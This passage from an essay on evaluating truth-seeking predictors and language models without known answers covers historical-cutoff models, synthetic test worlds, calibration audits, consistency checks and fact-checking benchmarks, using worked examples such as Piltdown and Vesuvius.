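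| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column suggest clean training text only for models that can recall events from their own period. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled almost nothing from its period, so its failure to recall later events doesn't show that its training text was clean. The questions also favour events that people remember today, because Luo and colleagues kept only questions that a modern model could answer.

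TypewriterLM knew about some events after its cutoff because of a failure at the first step of source criticism. The library's catalogue dates a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model for Classical Chinese, used a language model to classify books by date, and misclassified books could cause the same problem.

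The training text is also a narrow record of its time. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.7% of it, while Old Bailey court proceedings, which include the speech of people who never wrote a book, make up 0.07%. Luo and colleagues describe the result as one possible worldview of 1913, weighted towards the United States and Britain.

Such a model can help a historian find out what published writers took for granted before they knew what would happen next. Like a model trained on the biology textbooks of 1955, it has no special access to what was true. If asked for the date of the AD 79 eruption of Vesuvius, TypewriterLM might repeat August or one of the old November dates, but it should not answer 24 October, because nobody proposed that date until 1929. That date appears many times in the training data of a model trained on today's web.

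## Testing a predictor when the answers are missing

Suppose a predictor gives a 76% probability that Vesuvius erupted in August. Nobody can score this answer, because nobody knows the month for certain. We can only test the predictor on other questions and judge whether those results are evidence of its accuracy on this one.

### Invented worlds

Testers can mark every answer if they make up the facts themselves. They decide what happened, write the testimony, including the lies, and ask the predictor to work out the facts. They can also test it on motives, since they decide why each character lied. The predictor can't have read the answers in training.

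*The Synthetic Web* (2026) uses GPT-5 to generate small internets of this kind. Some sites are unreliable by design, and a site's credibility is unrelated to how often it publishes. The false claims, called honeypots, typically appear in one source and cite studies or quotations that no other page confirms, while true claims appear in several independent articles.

These clues make the puzzles solvable, but they also usually give the truth more support than the lie. A predictor could therefore do well by trusting any claim that several articles repeat, but it would then also accept the once widely repeated claim that humans have 48 chromosomes. In a harder world, most sites would repeat one mistake, and a single site would report a measurement that contradicts it.

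A method's score can vary greatly from one artificial dataset to another. Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017), in *From Appearance to Essence*, ran 12 truth discovery methods on artificial data with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of them got right. SimpleLCA estimates how often each source asserts the truth, and 3-Estimates also allows for the difficulty of each question.

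| Invented world | Majority vote | SimpleLCA | 3-Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of sources are right 80% of the time, the rest 20% | 99.2 | 99.6 | 19.6 |
| 80% of sources are right 20% of the time, the rest 80% | 58.7 | 87.1 | 18.4 |
| 80% of sources are always wrong, the rest always right | 30.6 | 96.2 | 30.6 |
| Each source's accuracy is random | 30.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Someone who had tried only the first three worlds would confidently choose SimpleLCA, but it would fail on two-thirds of the questions in the fourth. To predict how a method will do on real testimony, we need to know which world the real sources resemble, which is part of what we are trying to find out. Failures are more informative than successes, because a method that can't find the truth in a simple world with honest, independent witnesses is unlikely to find it in a real archive.

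Testers also have to decide how the predictor can tell whom to trust. For *The SMeL Test* (2025), GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia and less trustworthy sources, so a model can use what it already knows about their reputations. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) instead gives models invented informants with identical track records, who offer a natural or a spiritual cause for the same event. The experiment doesn't define either cause as true or false, so if a model gives less weight to a good record on spiritual claims, the researchers treat this as a finding about how far the record carries over rather than a mistake.

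The wording of a test can make a cautious model look incapable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models change their answers more when a claim comes from a more reliable source, and found them poor at this. But its main prompts only reported that a source had said something, and a sensible reader might discount all such hearsay. The researchers repeated the test with prompts stating that the model had found or verified the source's answer through a web search. If the low scores were due only to caution about hearsay, these prompts should raise them.

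### Answers that arrive late

Some questions are settled years after people first argue about them. In 1912, Charles Dawson and Arthur Smith Woodward presented a human-like skull and an ape-like jaw from a gravel pit at Piltdown, in England, as the remains of one early human. In 1953, scientists showed that the find was a forgery and that the jaw came from a modern ape. To test a model on this question, we could train it only on text from before 1953, since today's web includes accounts of the forgery. The model would estimate the probability that the skull and jaw belonged together, and we could score its estimate because we now know they did not.

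Researchers who test forecasts have the same problem. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that testing a model on past events is difficult without clear information about its training text. They used only questions about events after the training cutoff of every model they tested. These included 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024.

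A cutoff is harder to enforce for history, because one misdated book can reveal the answer, as the later volumes of old journals did for TypewriterLM. Publishing the predictions before the evidence arrives is safer. If a government plans to open its cabinet papers in 2030, testers can record a model's probabilities now. Survey researchers can do the same by asking for predictions about respondents before matching them to the voter file.

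The testers should also write down in advance what evidence would settle each claim, because what most archives contain is more testimony. A minister's diary can settle whether he wrote that he opposed a war, but not whether he opposed it. If the testers decide what counts as proof only after reading the diary, they may be tempted to count it whenever it agrees with the model.

### A calibration audit

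Suppose a predictor gives 200 historical claims a probability of 90% each. Later evidence settles 40 of them, and 30 prove true. If the predictor were calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often its claims prove true, about 36 of the 40 should have proved true.

If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, the probability of exactly k false claims among the 40 is

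C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from 40. Adding this up for k = 10 to 40 gives 0.005, so a calibrated predictor would do this badly only about once in 200 audits. This looks like strong evidence of overconfidence, but the calculation makes two assumptions that may be wrong.

It assumes that the claims are independent. If the 40 claims came from eight archives, and the five claims from each archive were either all true or all false, ten false claims would mean only two bad archives. The chance of two or more is

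1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.19

or about one audit in five.

The calculation also treats the settled claims as a random sample of the 200. In reality, people are more likely to investigate a claim that somebody disputes, and false claims probably attract more disputes. Suppose that exactly 90% of the claims were true, and that researchers settled one in six of the true ones and half of the false ones:

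| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims given 90% | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Settled later | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The audit would then find 30 true claims out of 40 even though the predictor was perfectly calibrated. The error can also run the other way, for example when a government burns the files that would have disproved its version of events. Courts have a similar problem with predictions of reoffending. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that nobody can verify such a prediction if the suspect is in jail. The known outcomes therefore come mostly from people a judge thought safe to release.

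Without any assumption about the other 160 claims, we can learn very little from the audit. The share of true claims among the 200 could be anywhere from 15%, if all 160 are false, to 95%, if all are true. Testers can do much better by drawing 40 claims at random before anyone looks for evidence and spending their whole budget on those. If they settled 36 of the 40 and 27 proved true, the share of true claims in the sample would be between 67.5% and 77.5%. That range would be good evidence of overconfidence, provided the claims were reasonably independent.

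A predictor can be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave 75% to each of the 40 settled claims would match the overall share of true claims but would not distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Forecasters therefore also use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the settled claims, giving 90% to everything scores 0.21 and giving 75% to everything scores 0.19, while giving 90% to the true claims and 10% to the false ones would score 0.01.

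### Answers that contradict each other

We can detect some errors without knowing the correct answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues tested models for violations of rules like this. A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

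Even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, sometimes contradicts itself. When there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching deliberately for positions that cause failures found up to nine times more of them than choosing positions at random, so a low average rate of contradictions doesn't rule out serious ones.

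Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten rules about probabilities. For example, a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, paraphrases must get the same probability, and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. To compare violations of different rules, they calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the model's probabilities. For a claim with probability p whose negation gets probability q, this guaranteed profit is

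−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p is 50% and q is 60%, the total is 110% and the profit is 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% total 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but the profit is 0.057 because the formula penalises errors more heavily near certainty.

The more consistent models also made better forecasts. For some rules, such as the one linking P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B), the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent on some rules, neither its forecasts nor its consistency on other rules improved. Capable models are probably more consistent and more accurate, so consistency is a useful sign of ability. Training a model to pass the checks would make consistency a less useful sign.

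A predictor can also pass every check and still be wrong about everything. Imagine one trained on what most textbooks printed about Piltdown in 1930:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The skull and jaw came from one individual | 90% |
| They came from two different individuals | 10% |
| The skull was human and the jaw came from an orangutan | 2% |
| Somebody planted the bones in the pit | 1% |

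The first two probabilities add up to 100%. The third statement implies the second, and its probability is lower, as it should be. The probabilities are consistent, but the predictor favors the wrong answer to all four questions. Consistency checks can only rule out impossible situations, so they miss a successful forgery, which describes a possible one.

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Researchers can measure a model's consistency now and its accuracy once the outcomes are known.

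### Predicting testimony the model has not seen

Another easy test is to hide some of the testimony and measure how probable the predictor rates it. A historian with 500 letters could train a model on 400 of them and score it on the rest. If the model gives the hidden letters very low probability, it is wrong about the people who wrote them. The test can't show whether the model is right about the events, because two models that differ only in which state of the world they call "true" predict the same letters, as the two accounts of the newspaper and the ships did.

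Fang and colleagues use a related idea to rank truth discovery methods without labels. Their procedure, *CompTruthHyp*, takes the answers that each method m chose and asks how probable the sources' claims would be if those answers were true. For questions with one right answer, it first calculates each source's accuracy τ_s, the share of its claims that m calls true. It then gives each claim the probability

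- τ_s if m calls the claim true
- (1 − τ_s) × w if m calls it false

where w is the share of support that this particular answer has among the false answers to the question, with less reliable sources counting for more. The method's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all claims, and the method with the highest score ranks first.

Here is how this works with Ada, Ben and Cal, when Cal copies Ben. Suppose they answer ten questions, and Ben and Cal differ from Ada on four. If a method accepts all of Ada's answers, her accuracy is 1 and her claims contribute ln 1 = 0. Ben and Cal each have an accuracy of 0.6 and contribute

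6 ln 0.6 + 4 ln 0.4 = −6.73

for a total of −13.46. If another method accepts all of Ben's answers, only Ada has errors to explain, and the total is −6.73. CompTruthHyp therefore ranks the second method first, treating the claims as about 840 times more probable under its answers. It would do this even if Ada were right every time, because it assumes that sources are independent and so counts Ben's mistakes twice.

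With independent sources, the procedure ranked the 12 methods fairly well. When 80% of the sources were right only 20% of the time, its ranking was about as close to the correct one as a ranking based on labels for 40% of the questions. When 80% of the sources were always wrong, it still found the best method but got much of the remaining order wrong.

Fang and colleagues say that CompTruthHyp always identified the best method, but one of their examples is doubtful. On data where the sources ranged from always wrong to always right, they report an accuracy of exactly 42.0% for 3-Estimates at every sample size. Their smallest samples contained only ten questions, and no method can get 42% of ten questions right. Their results on real data can't confirm the claim either, because they measured the other rankings by their distance from CompTruthHyp's own.

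They also argue that a few labels are misleading, because they had to label 60% of the questions before all 12 methods were ranked correctly. But choosing a method doesn't require the full ranking. With just ten random labels, SimpleLCA came first in both of the worlds where most sources were usually or always wrong. If someone can get a small random sample of verified answers, it is therefore probably more useful than a ranking made without labels.

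### Asking what is so and what people say

The assumptions behind the Scientist AI need a different kind of test, because a network could predict testimony well while confusing facts with claims. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing factual and attributed versions of the same claim, as described earlier, and reading samples of the Explainer's suggestions to see whether facts about the world are central to them. They also recommend asking factual questions on subjects that the training data covers mostly through people's claims. This last check is probably the most important one for questions about wants and motives.

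To make the comparison directly, a tester would ask the predictor for the probability that x is true and the probability that a member of some group would say x, on topics where the tester knows the two differ. The table gives some possible questions and roughly what a good predictor trained on current text should answer. The turnout figures are the invented ones from the survey example.

| Statement x | Group | x is true | Group member says x |
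|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | Flat Earth Society members | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes | Biologists in 1950 | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| This graduate voted | Graduates in the survey | 70% | 90% |
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | Physics teachers | Near 100% | Near 100% |

A predictor that treats everything the group says as true would give the same number in both columns. The last row is a control for the opposite fault. A predictor that had only learned to discount what people say would get the first two rows right but the last row wrong.

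A predictor could pass this test and still make the subtler mistake of reporting what informed people accept instead of what is true. To check for this, testers could train a model only on text up to 1955, or invent a world in which every expert shares a mistake and one instrument's log contradicts it. They could also make a new measurement and keep it unpublished until after the test.

Testers can't expect the 1955 model to answer 46, but it should assign a noticeably lower probability to "human cells contain 48 chromosomes" than to "a biologist will say that human cells contain 48 chromosomes". The test can be stricter in the invented world, because the log contains enough evidence for the predictor to reject the experts' view.

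### Using experts' verdicts as the answers

When testers can't establish the facts, they often use experts' judgements instead. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 language models to predict these ratings and compared their performance on 6,137 claims.

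The scores are *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. For the last column, the models also received the six most relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* attributes the improvement to better evidence. DeVerna and colleagues likewise conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system put the right article among the six summaries for 98% of the claims. A model could score well by copying the verdict without considering the evidence. The researchers would have needed to remove the verdicts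 to find out whether the model had reasoned from the evidence.

Web search leaked the answers too. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, even when it received no summaries. An earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), excluded PolitiFact's pages from the search results to prevent this. That is sensible, but other sites may repeat the verdicts, and a model may have learned them in training.

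The low scores without help are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o matched the verdict on 27% of the claims, while somebody who always answered "False" would have matched 31%. Part of the difficulty is the fine scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when the ratings were reduced to true or false. "Pants on Fire" means that a claim is false and also "ridiculous", and no fact about the world settles the second part. Other ratings depend on whether a claim omits important context. (The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores say little about the best systems of late 2026.)

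A PolitiFact verdict is itself a communication act. It is usually better evidence than a politician's word, because the fact-checkers publish their reasons, but a test that uses it as the right answer rewards agreement with the fact-checkers, even when they are wrong. Suppose fact-checkers are right about 90% of claims. A predictor that was right about every claim would score 90% against their verdicts, while one that matched every verdict, including the mistaken ones, would score 100%. Testers could reduce this problem by using only claims that the fact-checkers settled with a record or measurement, and by scoring the predictor against that record or measurement instead of the verdict.

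PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check. In this sample, 45% were "False" or "Pants on Fire" and only 10% were "True". A predictor that used these as base rates would greatly underestimate the probability that an ordinary political statement, such as one giving the date of a meeting, is true.

### When to give no answer

DeVerna and colleagues also let the models answer "Not enough information". The researchers counted a claim as lacking information if the search system had failed to find PolitiFact's article on it. This standard is rough, because a model may know the answer without the article. By this measure, the models were poor at recognising when to abstain. They gave a rating about 90% of the time, and often did so when the right article was missing.

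Bengio and colleagues suggest using two thresholds. The system answers "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. In a separate procedure, the system withholds a prediction if releasing it would increase the risk of serious harm too much. Users should be able to tell an "Unknown" from a withheld prediction, because only the "Unknown" gives them information about the evidence.

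The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 + c)

When a mistake loses nine points, the threshold is 90%, but this threshold only works if p is the real chance of being right. If claims that the predictor puts slightly above 90% prove true only 75% of the time, as the settled claims in the audit did, each answer scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points on average. Until the testers have checked a random sample, they can't tell whether the predictor should be answering these questions.

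Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for the predictor's error in approximating the posterior. If that error could be as large as three percentage points, a user who needs 90% should require 93%. The margin does not protect against a posterior that is wrong because of a bad prior or a mistake that all the sources share.

The predictor needs to try more than one reasonable set of assumptions. The probability that the boiler is safe, given the ten witnesses, is about 99.9% if they are unconnected but 92% if they may share a stake. A user who requires 95% should get no answer unless there is good evidence that the witnesses are unconnected. The predictor should also answer "Unknown" when asked which month Vesuvius erupted, since the probability of August could be 24% or 76% depending on how often it assumes somebody cleaned a wall.

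A predictor that abstains on a fact may still be able to answer a question about what people said. It might have no good evidence of why a minister resigned but be almost certain that he blamed his health in his resignation letter. It should then report what he wrote, clearly worded as a statement about the letter, and leave open why he resigned.
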